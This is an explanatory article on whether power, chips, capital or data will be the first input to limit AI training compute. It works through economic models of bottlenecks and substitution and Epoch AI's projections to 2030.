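# Which input will limit AI scaling first: power, chips, capital or data

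## What AI scaling needs, and what it means for one input to bind

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computation, usually on more data. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images or practice tasks through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI computing, finds that this total has grown roughly fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, or about 125-fold every three years.

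AI computation runs on physical chips, which draw electricity inside buildings paid for in advance. Scaling therefore depends on chipmakers, power companies, builders and lenders, few of which have ever had to grow nearly as fast as AI computation. Informed people disagree about which of them will fall behind first, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

### From FLOP to chips, gigawatts and dollars

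Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about twenty times the largest publicly known run, the one behind xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. (Most leading companies no longer publish the figure, so bigger runs may already have happened.)

The developer uses Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. NVIDIA rates one Rubin at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that saves time and power. No real run reaches the rated speed, because chips sit idle while data travel between them. A 2024 Epoch AI report on whether scaling could continue to 2030 put the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, over 72 days. That is about 40% of the chips' rated speed. The calculation here assumes 40% again and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

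| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by one chip | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁸ ÷ (6 × 10²²) | about 165,000 Rubin GPUs |
| Power, servers only | 2,300 racks × 190–230 kW | 0.44–0.53 GW |
| Power, whole site | servers × 1.14 | 0.50–0.60 GW |
| Cost to build the site | server GW × $44 billion | $19–23 billion |
| Cost of using it for 100 days | server GW × $8.5 billion a year × 100/365 | $1.0–1.2 billion |

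The rack figure, for 72 GPUs, comes from Hashrate Index, a trade blog. The extra 14% is the allowance for cooling and electrical losses in Epoch AI's model of a site with one gigawatt of servers. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a configuration it calls MaxLPS. At that ratio the run would need only 0.41 GW, less than the racks alone would draw on Hashrate Index's figures.

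The building cost uses Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has put it as high as $50 billion, according to partner content in The Information. The yearly cost of use comes from the one-gigawatt model, which assumes NVIDIA's previous generation of servers, so a Rubin site could well cost more.

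The last two rows differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Someone has to raise about $20 billion before the run can start, but the run uses up only about $1 billion of the site's value, because the site goes on to serve other runs and paying customers for years.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. In 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA rates Rubin at only 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the same run would need about 720,000 chips. Stretching the run to nine months would cut the 8-bit figure to about 60,000. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models, the largest and most advanced of their day, have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs much longer than nine months make little sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with an uncertainty range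 of 2025 to 2029. After that, more FLOP has to come from more or better chips.

The power a training run needs grows much more slowly than its FLOP. The Llama run needed about 27 megawatts for the whole installation. The run in the example is 250 times larger but needs only roughly twenty times the power, mostly because newer chips do more work per watt and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy than the 16-bit arithmetic used for Llama.

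### What each input consists of

A finished AI chip combines three scarce products: a logic wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A shortage of any one holds up the chip. The logic wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints the processor's circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, does this for most AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data; one Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of it. In *The Rise of “Watt's Law”*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maryam Khan Cope likens the flow of data to a conveyor belt: when it slows, expensive processors stand idle and still burn electricity. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this too, and calls its version CoWoS. Large clusters also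 need fast networking equipment, since thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

Supplying electricity takes power stations, transmission lines, transformers and permission to connect to the grid, though some data centres generate their own power on site. People quote gigawatts for the chips alone, for the servers that hold them, or for the whole site including cooling. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get the figure for the whole site. On that basis, running every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

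The cost of buildings covers the land, the shell, cooling equipment, substations, cables and the electricians to install them. These and other non-computing costs make up $14 billion of the $44 billion estimate.

Capital is the money that pays for all this before any revenue arrives. Companies take it from their profits, borrow it or raise it by selling shares. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), expects worldwide capital expenditure (capex) on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026.

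Data stands somewhat apart from the rest, since it does not help to run a chip. It affects how much computation is worth doing. A standard approximation for training on text is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens processed

where a token is a word or piece of a word. With 10²⁸ FLOP and 100 trillion tokens, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters at work on each token. A developer who runs out of good text can train a bigger model on the same text or repeat the text, but with diminishing returns. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, much of it poor, and thought that text written by AI models might add substantially to the supply. Making such text takes compute as well.

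### Binding constraints, ceilings and lead times

A small bakery has flour for 100 loaves a day, staff for 80 and an oven that can bake 60, so it sells 60. Each input sets a ceiling, which is the output it would allow if the others were unlimited. The oven is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output now. More flour would not raise output. Economists use the term shadow price for the amount that one more unit of an input would add.

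A developer that owns 40,000 Rubin GPUs but has only 50 megawatts of power can run about 20,000 of them at NVIDIA's ratio of power to GPUs. Any additional chips would sit unused. Another 50 megawatts would double the developer's working compute, unless something else, such as cooling, bound first.

An input's cost is a poor guide to whether it binds. A bakery without yeast can't make bread, though yeast is among the cheapest things it buys. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the analyst Stacy Rasgon that the foundry, which makes the wafers, receives only 2.5 to 3% of a data centre's capital cost. Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. The price and usage assumptions in Epoch AI's model imply that it costs about $0.6 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers, out of a total of $8.5 billion. Rasgon assumes a much higher price per unit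 and gets $1.3 billion.

Lead time is the time between ordering something and being able to use it. If a baker can get flour in a day but a new oven takes four months, an oven shortage will last much longer than a flour shortage. An input can therefore bind this year but not in 2029, so a claim about which input will run short first means little without a date.

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity supplied for a 1% rise in price, over a stated period. If hotel prices in a town rise by 50% for a festival weekend and owners open 1% more rooms, the elasticity over that weekend is 0.02. If prices stay that high and builders have added 40% more rooms five years later, the elasticity over five years is 0.8. When elasticity is near zero, higher bids mostly decide who gets the existing rooms.

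### One run, one company, the world

"What limits AI scaling?" can refer to the largest single training run, all of one company's computing power, or the world's total. To compare these, analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. A Rubin GPU counts as nearly nine H100s.

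The size of a single run depends on how many chips one developer can make work together. The 165,000 Rubins in the example are equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI projected that the largest single data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, would reach about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, so the example run could not finish there in 100 days. The developer could train for longer or join several sites into one cluster, but joining sites is uncommon today, and developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale. The largest site may also not host the largest run, because its owner may split the chips among many jobs.

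A company's compute also has to cover experiments and inference, the running of finished models for users. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.2 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and divided them roughly evenly between inference and research and development. OpenAI's disclosures show 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Denain and Wu point out that the final training run is only the last step of a long process of experiments and abandoned models. Compute for the final run can even fall while total compute for research and development rises. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

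By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI guesses that 12 to 16 million of these were running, and that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. A single company can therefore grow by renting capacity that would otherwise have gone to others, while the world's total can grow only if more chips are made and installed. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A chip shortage can limit the world's total while one rich buyer keeps expanding, at least until there is little capacity left to outbid others for. In You's illustration, two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute, and grow a third faster than the total, would double their share in two and a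 half years and hold about 80% within five.

### The rival claims

For power, Cope argues in the CSIS paper that electricity supply has replaced silicon as the limit on how fast anyone can deploy new compute. For chips, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the recent shortage of very large models both to AI companies running out of GPUs and to researchers finding cheaper ways to get better performance out of compute. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were then limiting chip production. For capital, You argues in the Epoch AI newsletter that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's compute, growing their compute fourfold a year would require capex to more than double annually, which he thinks is feasible only if AI speeds up the whole economy. Partner content in The Information, based on a panel of executives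 from three firms that rent out AI chips, makes the blunter claim that capital is already the main bottleneck. For data, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024 that computing power keeps growing while the supply of training text does not, because there is only one internet.

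## Two economic models of a limit: the lowest ceiling and the joint optimum

Each rival claim about power, chips, capital and data assumes that one input is the limit and the rest are plentiful. That is reasonable if the inputs can't substitute for each other. If they can, a developer who is short of one input can use more of another, and several inputs can limit compute at the same time. Economists have a model for each case, and the two models can give different answers from the same figures.

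### Fixed proportions

A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. A workshop with 7 frames and 20 wheels can build 7 bicycles, and six wheels stay on the shelf. Economists write this as a Leontief production function, after the economist Wassily Leontief:

output = min(frames ÷ 1, wheels ÷ 2)

The lowest-ceiling model applies the same rule to AI. An analyst estimates how much compute the available supply of each input, such as chips or power, would allow, and takes the smallest figure as the limit. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 used this method and found that power had the lowest ceiling. The method is popular partly because specialists can divide the work, so an electricity analyst can estimate the power ceiling without knowing anything about chip packaging.

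In the workshop, frames have a shadow price of one bicycle and wheels a shadow price of zero. If the workshop instead has 7 frames and 14 wheels, one more of either adds nothing, but losing one means one fewer bicycle. A well-planned data centre is similar, because its owner doesn't want to pay for transformers that no chip will use. The owner can therefore expand it only by adding all the inputs together.

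Stanford University's *Economics of the AI Supercycle*, a seminar on the AI business, has an online simulator that applies the lowest-ceiling rule. The user sets a yearly growth rate for each of four supplies, and the simulator uses the smallest as the growth rate of usable compute. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) and 15% for energy capacity. Energy is therefore the bottleneck, and usable compute grows by 15% a year while demand grows by 310%. Raising chip production to 80% does not change the result, because energy still grows at 15%.

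The slowest-growing input need not be the scarcest. Suppose the world has enough chips for 10 units of compute and enough power for 30, and that chip supply grows at the simulator's rate of 45% a year and power supply at 15%. Chips then limit compute, which can grow by 45% a year until the chip ceiling catches up with the power ceiling after nearly five years. A rule based only on growth rates would wrongly identify power as the limit from the first day.

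The simulator's rates also measure different things. Energy capacity is measured in gigawatts, and a gigawatt supports more compute each year as chips improve. Epoch AI found that AI chips' computing speed per watt grew about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that continues, 15% growth in power supports about 47% growth in compute, slightly faster than the simulator's figure for chips. The rate for memory bandwidth is the improvement per chip, so total bandwidth also depends on how many chips people buy.

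Stanford University calls the simulator "a pedagogical toy, not a forecasting model" and lists several of its simplifications, including that it treats the factors as independent and allows only one bottleneck. The simulator also doesn't allow substitution between factors, which can change the answer substantially.

### Old chips, new chips and one gigawatt

Suppose a company can get 300,000 new chips that each give 4 units of compute and draw 2 kW. It can also get 1,000,000 older chips that each give 1 unit and draw 1 kW. It has 1 GW of power, or 1,000,000 kW.

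An analyst who counts only new chips finds a chip ceiling of 300,000 × 4 = 1.2 million units. The company has enough power for 500,000 chips, so the power ceiling is 500,000 × 4 = 2 million units. Chips are therefore the limiting input, and the company has 400,000 kW to spare.

The company can do better by filling the spare power with old chips. It wants to choose the number of new chips (N) and old chips (O) that make

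4N + O

as large as possible, while 2N + O stays within 1,000,000 kW, N within 300,000 and O within 1,000,000. A new chip gives 2 units per kilowatt and an old one gives 1, so the new chips get power first. They use 600,000 kW. The other 400,000 kW run 400,000 old chips, and the total comes to 1.6 million units. This is the joint optimum, a third above the lowest-ceiling answer, and both power and new chips bind.

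One more kilowatt runs one more old chip and adds 1 unit of output, so power has a shadow price of 1 unit per kilowatt. One more new chip adds 4 units, but it needs 2 kW, so the company has to switch off two old chips and lose 2 units. A new chip's shadow price is therefore 2 units. Old chips have a shadow price of zero because 600,000 of them are already idle. As a check, 1,000,000 kW at 1 unit each plus 300,000 new chips at 2 units each equals the total output of 1.6 million units.

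Another 100 MW would add 100,000 units, the same as another 50,000 new chips. Counting new chips alone would have put the value of a kilowatt at zero and a new chip at 4 units, and a government that relied on this count would wrongly conclude that new power stations were no use to the company.

Shadow prices hold only over a certain range. With the same stock of chips and different amounts of power, they come out like this:

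| Power available | Compute | One more kW adds | One more new chip adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW | 1.0 million units | 2 units | 0 |
| 1.0 GW | 1.6 million units | 1 unit | 2 units |
| 1.8 GW | 2.2 million units | 0 | 4 units |

Power alone binds at half a gigawatt, and power stops mattering above 1.6 GW, when every chip the company can get is running.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that data centres phase out many of their GPUs about every three years, which puts millions of used ones on the market each time. It describes a cluster of 128 V100s, a GPU that NVIDIA released in 2018, which cost $32,000 including all the other parts and ran a large language model. By March 2026 the same equipment cost $22,000. Using old chips to answer users' questions could free new ones for training, where slow chips would hold up fast ones. This would raise the world's total compute only if the old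 chips had been idle.

### How easily one input replaces another

Most inputs can't replace each other as neatly as two kinds of chip can. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers use when their relative price changes by 1%. If power becomes 10% more expensive relative to chips, and operators respond by using 5% more chips per kilowatt, σ is about 0.5.

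A common formula assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. For chips C and power P it is

compute = A × [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

A stands for general efficiency and a for the weight of chips. As σ falls towards zero the formula turns into the Leontief function, and as σ rises without limit the inputs become perfect substitutes. To see what lies between, give both inputs equal weight, start with compute at 1.00, and add power while the number of chips stays the same:

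| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Compute if power doubles | Compute if power is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, chips eventually cap compute however much power arrives. If σ is 1 or higher, they never do, although each extra gigawatt adds less than the one before. The dispute about bottlenecks is therefore largely about whether σ is near zero, somewhat below 1, or higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines whether people, compute or data could hold back AI that improves itself, likewise argues that an input can become a bottleneck only to the extent that other inputs can't replace it.

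Nobody has good estimates of σ. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a σ of about 0.83 for compute and data, but this is an assumption based on the shape of scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its compute and data. In those formulas, unlimited compute with a fixed amount of data still leaves some error that only more data could remove. That supports a σ below 1 but doesn't determine its value.

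*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and researchers' labour. When the input was all research compute, σ was 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. When the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10, which is within the margin of error of zero, or no substitution. The result therefore depended on how the model defined compute, and an argument about chips and power could easily run into the same problem.

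*The Joule Point* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) measured one way of using more chips to save electricity. The researchers ran 20 AI models on several NVIDIA GPUs while limiting the power each card could draw. The larger cards used the least electricity per answer at 43 to 46% of rated power. Each request then took about 1.2 times as long, so an operator would need about 1.2 times as many cards for the same output, but the cards used roughly 30% less energy.

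An operator with a fixed supply of electricity could therefore get about 1.4 times as much output (1 ÷ 0.7) by running about 1.7 times as many cards. The gain for a whole site would be smaller, since the measurements cover only the cards. Fifteen of the 20 models were convolutional networks, an older type used mostly for images, and none of the tests involved training.

Below the most efficient setting, energy per answer rises again because a card draws some power however slowly it works. Past that point, extra cards save no more electricity. The CES formula doesn't include this limit, so it can describe small changes well but be badly wrong about large ones.

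Incentives can also prevent a substitution that engineers could make, because the person in control may gain nothing from it. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that customers who rent GPUs by the hour save money by running them at full power, while someone else pays the electricity bill.

### A planner who chooses everything at once

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy and looks for a joint optimum. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, AI hardware, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides computing power between training models and running them. A computer adjusts all these choices together to find the plan that makes consumption over the coming decades as valuable as possible. If another dollar of software research would do more than another dollar of chips, the planner shifts money from chips to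 software research.

GATE allows some substitutions and restricts others. Running a model for longer on a hard problem can make up for less training. On the default setting, 100 times more compute per task replaces a tenfold larger training run, up to a maximum. But human and AI work on different tasks combine through a CES function with a ρ of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.6, so tasks that AI can't do limit the output of the whole economy. In Epoch AI's example with a ρ of −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks would raise total output only 2.25-fold.

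The model also has no firm ceiling on how many chips the world can add in a year. Adding them faster just costs more. If g is the compute added in a year as a share of what already exists, the default settings multiply the normal cost by

[(2g + 1)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8g

The price per unit rises to about twice its normal level when the stock grows by 25% in a year, 3.75 times when it grows by 50%, and ten times when it doubles. The 2 in the formula is a timescale of two years, which Epoch AI took from a sample of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020. The power of four reflects a judgement that AI chips are much harder to scale up than ordinary equipment.

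The default looks too steep for the present boom. Chip sales have grown fast enough to more than double the stock each year, yet buyers have paid nowhere near ten times the normal price. Suppliers may be drawing on factories they began building years earlier, in which case higher costs may still be coming.

GATE can't be used to predict whether power or chips will be the limit, because it has a single good called compute. The paper leaves representing energy, chip manufacturing and data separately to later versions. The model also assumes a planner who, by default, knows how AI progress will unfold. Real companies compete, have to guess at future progress, and hold on to chips and power contracts that others could use better, so they will usually get less from the same inputs than a joint optimum would.

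### When the ceilings are uncertain

If inputs can't replace each other at all, the lowest ceiling is the limit. An analyst who estimates the median of each ceiling and takes the smallest will usually overestimate the limit, even if every median is right.

In this example, the ceilings for power, chips and data each have a median of 100 and a 90% range of 10 to 1,000. Each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Epoch AI's 2024 range for a training run on power from many sites also spanned a factor of 100.

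Each ceiling has an even chance of being above 100. If they are independent, the chance that all three are above 100 is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The median of the lowest ceiling is the value that all three have an even chance of exceeding together. Each ceiling must exceed that value with a probability of 0.794, because 0.794³ is about 0.5. On these distributions, three ceilings with medians of 100 therefore give a combined limit with a median of about 32 and a 90% range of roughly 5 to 160.

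The median of the lowest ceiling also depends on how the ceilings are correlated. A recession could cut investment in chip factories and power stations together, and an AI boom could raise both. If the correlation between the logarithms of each pair of ceilings is 0.5, the median rises to about 44. If the ceilings move in perfect step, it returns to 100. If they tend to move in opposite directions, say because chip factories and power plants compete for the same electricians, it falls below 32.

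Wide ranges also make it hard to say which input will bind first. If the median for power falls to 70 and the other two stay at 100, power becomes the best single guess. That guess is still more likely to be wrong than right, because power is the lowest of the three independent ceilings only about 41% of the time.

Uncertainty therefore makes the lowest-ceiling method too optimistic, while ignoring substitution makes it too pessimistic. These errors may partly cancel.

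### Months and years

The lowest-ceiling model is close to the truth inside a finished data center. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt cluster with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, whose operators wanted to get as much compute as possible from a fixed power budget. A large training job keeps its chips in step, so a few slow chips delay the rest. Operators can raise the power limit for the whole job only as far as the power line with the least room allows, even if other lines have spare capacity.

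Over several years, a company can change almost everything. It can order chips that do more work per watt, build where the grid has spare capacity, or generate its own electricity. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) notes that on-site generation takes years to build, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a grid connection may take four years in congested regions, two years longer than faster options. The second paper counts the compute lost while waiting as a cost and values it at the market rent for GPUs, which is in effect a shadow price in dollars.

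The binding input can change over time, as it does for the company with 1 GW. In the first few months it has only its 300,000 new chips on site, which supply 1.2 million units of compute, and new chips bind. Within a year it moves in 400,000 old chips, compute reaches 1.6 million units, and both new chips and power bind. A few years later it has bought another 200,000 new chips. Its 500,000 new chips now use the entire gigawatt and supply 2 million units, and only power binds.

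More than one input may limit scaling at a given date. Two inputs can both have positive shadow prices, as power and new chips did at 1.6 million units. Companies can also be short of different inputs. One may have a site with power but no chips, while another has chips in a warehouse because it lacks power. A trade between them would raise total compute without anyone making more of either input, but contracts and rivalry may prevent it.

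Suppose a company can buy any amount of every input at a steady price. It will keep buying whichever adds the most compute per dollar until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. In the 1 GW case, where a new chip adds twice as much compute as a kilowatt, the company should buy chips if a new chip costs less than two kilowatts of power capacity. If a chip costs more than that, it should buy power for its idle old chips. Once the returns are equal, no physical input is scarcer than another, and only the company's budget limits its compute.

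## Projections of how far each input could stretch

Nobody has the figures to calculate the best combination of inputs for the whole AI industry, so published projections use simpler methods. Some estimate a ceiling for each input from what suppliers plan to make. Others extend the past growth of AI training to 2030 and test whether suppliers could support it. A ceiling based on suppliers' plans is too low if high prices lead them to produce more than they planned. An extended trend is often too high because it includes no limit on growth.

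### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 study is dated, but much later work builds on it or updates it. The researchers estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and latency (the delay while chips finish a step and exchange results) would each allow in 2030. They set a low, middle and high value for each unknown, such as the growth of GPU production. A computer then drew random combinations of these values and calculated the largest run each would allow.

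The power projection starts from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. At 15% growth a year, roughly what utilities and outside analysts expected, capacity would reach 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary data centres would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW it had at the end of 2023. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into training. One training run could then draw about 8 GW.

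"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" converts gigawatts into FLOP by scaling up Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But by 2030, chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW, which is within the projected 8 GW.

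For chips, they started from the two shortages of 2024, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. They assumed that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. After applying the same 26%, they got a median of about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. Wafer supply hardly affected the result, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process.

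| Input | Range for the largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The middle figure for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the other middle figures are the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges. The power range assumes that a developer can spread one training run across many sites. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would allow 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹.

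Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. That figure is the middle of the power range. If the four ranges are independent, lognormal and each cover 80% of the probability, the median of the lowest of the four ceilings is about 1.1 × 10²⁹, and power is the lowest in about 60% of cases. Epoch AI assumed that power and chip production would tend to grow together, which would raise this median part of the way back towards 2 × 10²⁹.

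The researchers also thought power was easier to expand than chips. The energy industry is less concentrated, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. They estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs. But they limited their power projection to the growth that utilities and analysts were forecasting, because transmission lines take about ten years and politics could block new plants. Their power ceiling is therefore closer to a forecast of ordinary growth than to an estimate of what a determined buyer could get.

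### Why data and latency ranked low

The data ceiling is by far the most uncertain, partly because the largest useful run grows with the square of the data. Epoch AI used a rule called Chinchilla scaling, under which a model trains best on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives

FLOP ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

One projection puts the usable data in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, a 50-fold range that corresponds to about a 2,500-fold range in FLOP.

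By this formula, the indexed web's 500 trillion tokens of text would allow a training run of only about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than the middle estimate for power. Images and video raise that limit, since the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens. Nobody knows whether a model learns as much about reasoning from 22 tokens of video as from 22 tokens of text. The estimate also depends heavily on the 22-token figure, which Epoch AI thought could be anywhere from 2 to 290.

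The 2024 ceiling left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. Since then developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. If a company has 100,000 programming problems with automatic tests, its model can write a thousand solutions to each, and the tests pick out the ones that work. A modest stock of human-made problems can use a lot of compute this way. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole won't.

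Synthetic data makes the data limit partly a compute limit. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that producing good synthetic data for a training run would take about as much compute as the run itself. A developer with enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could then use only about half of that for training. Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in mathematics and code. If the checker makes mistakes, extra compute eventually stops improving the data. A model trained mostly on the output of other models may also get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The data ceiling has therefore probably risen a lot for programming and much less for areas such as legal judgement.

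Latency limits a training run because the model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but past a certain size, making a batch larger adds little to what the model learns from it.

In the earlier example of a 10²⁸ run, the developer trains on 100 trillion tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size outsiders have guessed for OpenAI's GPT-4, that makes about 1.7 million batches. Epoch AI put the unavoidable delay in a very large cluster at about 400 microseconds per layer for each batch. If the model has 400 layers, the delays add up to about three days of a 100-day run. This total grows more slowly than the size of the run, so latency starts to limit training only at around 10³⁰ to 10³². Engineers could raise that threshold further with different network layouts.

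### What has changed since 2024

Data-centre power has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US power companies, published scenarios for data centres' electricity consumption. In the fastest, consumption grew by 15% a year, the same as Epoch AI's central rate, and reached 9.1% of US electricity by 2030, according to Energy Central's *AI, Data Centers And Load Growth*. Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* (2026) reports that EPRI's new range is 9 to 17%, so its lowest projection is now about as high as its highest was in 2024.

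Epoch AI projected 30 GW for AI in the United States in 2030, but the country may reach that level years earlier. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel said he expected the country to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity that year. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centres and chip factories.

Chip supply has grown near the top of the range projected in 2024. Production growth of 30 to 100% and a 44% improvement in chips give 1.9 to 2.9 times as much new compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that new compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. But the spare wafer capacity included in the study's projection is largely gone. Chipmakers met part of the demand for AI chips by moving capacity away from phones and personal computers. Patel says that NVIDIA is now TSMC's largest customer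 and that little more capacity can be moved.

The study also overestimated the share of compute that goes to training. It assumed a company would use 80% of its compute to train new models, whereas OpenAI uses about half for research and training combined.

### Trends carried forward to 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, projects demand by extending past growth. Each year, the largest AI clusters have used 1.6 times as many chips, and the chips have become 1.6 times as fast. Five more years of growth from the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus would give about 2 million chips. Hardware costs and power needs have doubled every year, so the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) reports.

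The $200 billion roughly fits later cost estimates. If the 9 GW covers the whole site, the servers draw about 8 GW and, at $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, would cost about $240 billion.

The paper then compared each need with likely supply. Two million chips would be 1 to 27% of the world's yearly output in 2030, so the researchers thought enough chips would be available. They thought the money probably would be too, given commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project. Power looked hardest to secure, because no existing industrial site draws close to 9 GW. The growth trend has held up so far. At 2.5 times a year, the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips at the start of 2025 would become about 800,000 by July 2026, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million by then.

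In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest individual training runs would probably draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. At the time, the largest runs drew about 100 to 150 MW, according to S&P Global. Starting from 125 MW, power would reach 4 GW after five years if it doubled annually and 16 GW if it grew about 2.6 times a year, so a modest difference in the growth rate makes a fourfold difference by 2030.

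According to the American Public Power Association, the same forecast put US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025 and possibly more than 50 GW by 2030. At 50 GW, a 16 GW training run would take almost a third of the country's AI power. The 5 GW estimate looks low compared with the 30 GW that all AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would draw, even if some were not yet running.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* applies the same method to the whole industry. Epoch assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch sees three credible reasons the trend might break: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how developers make AI.

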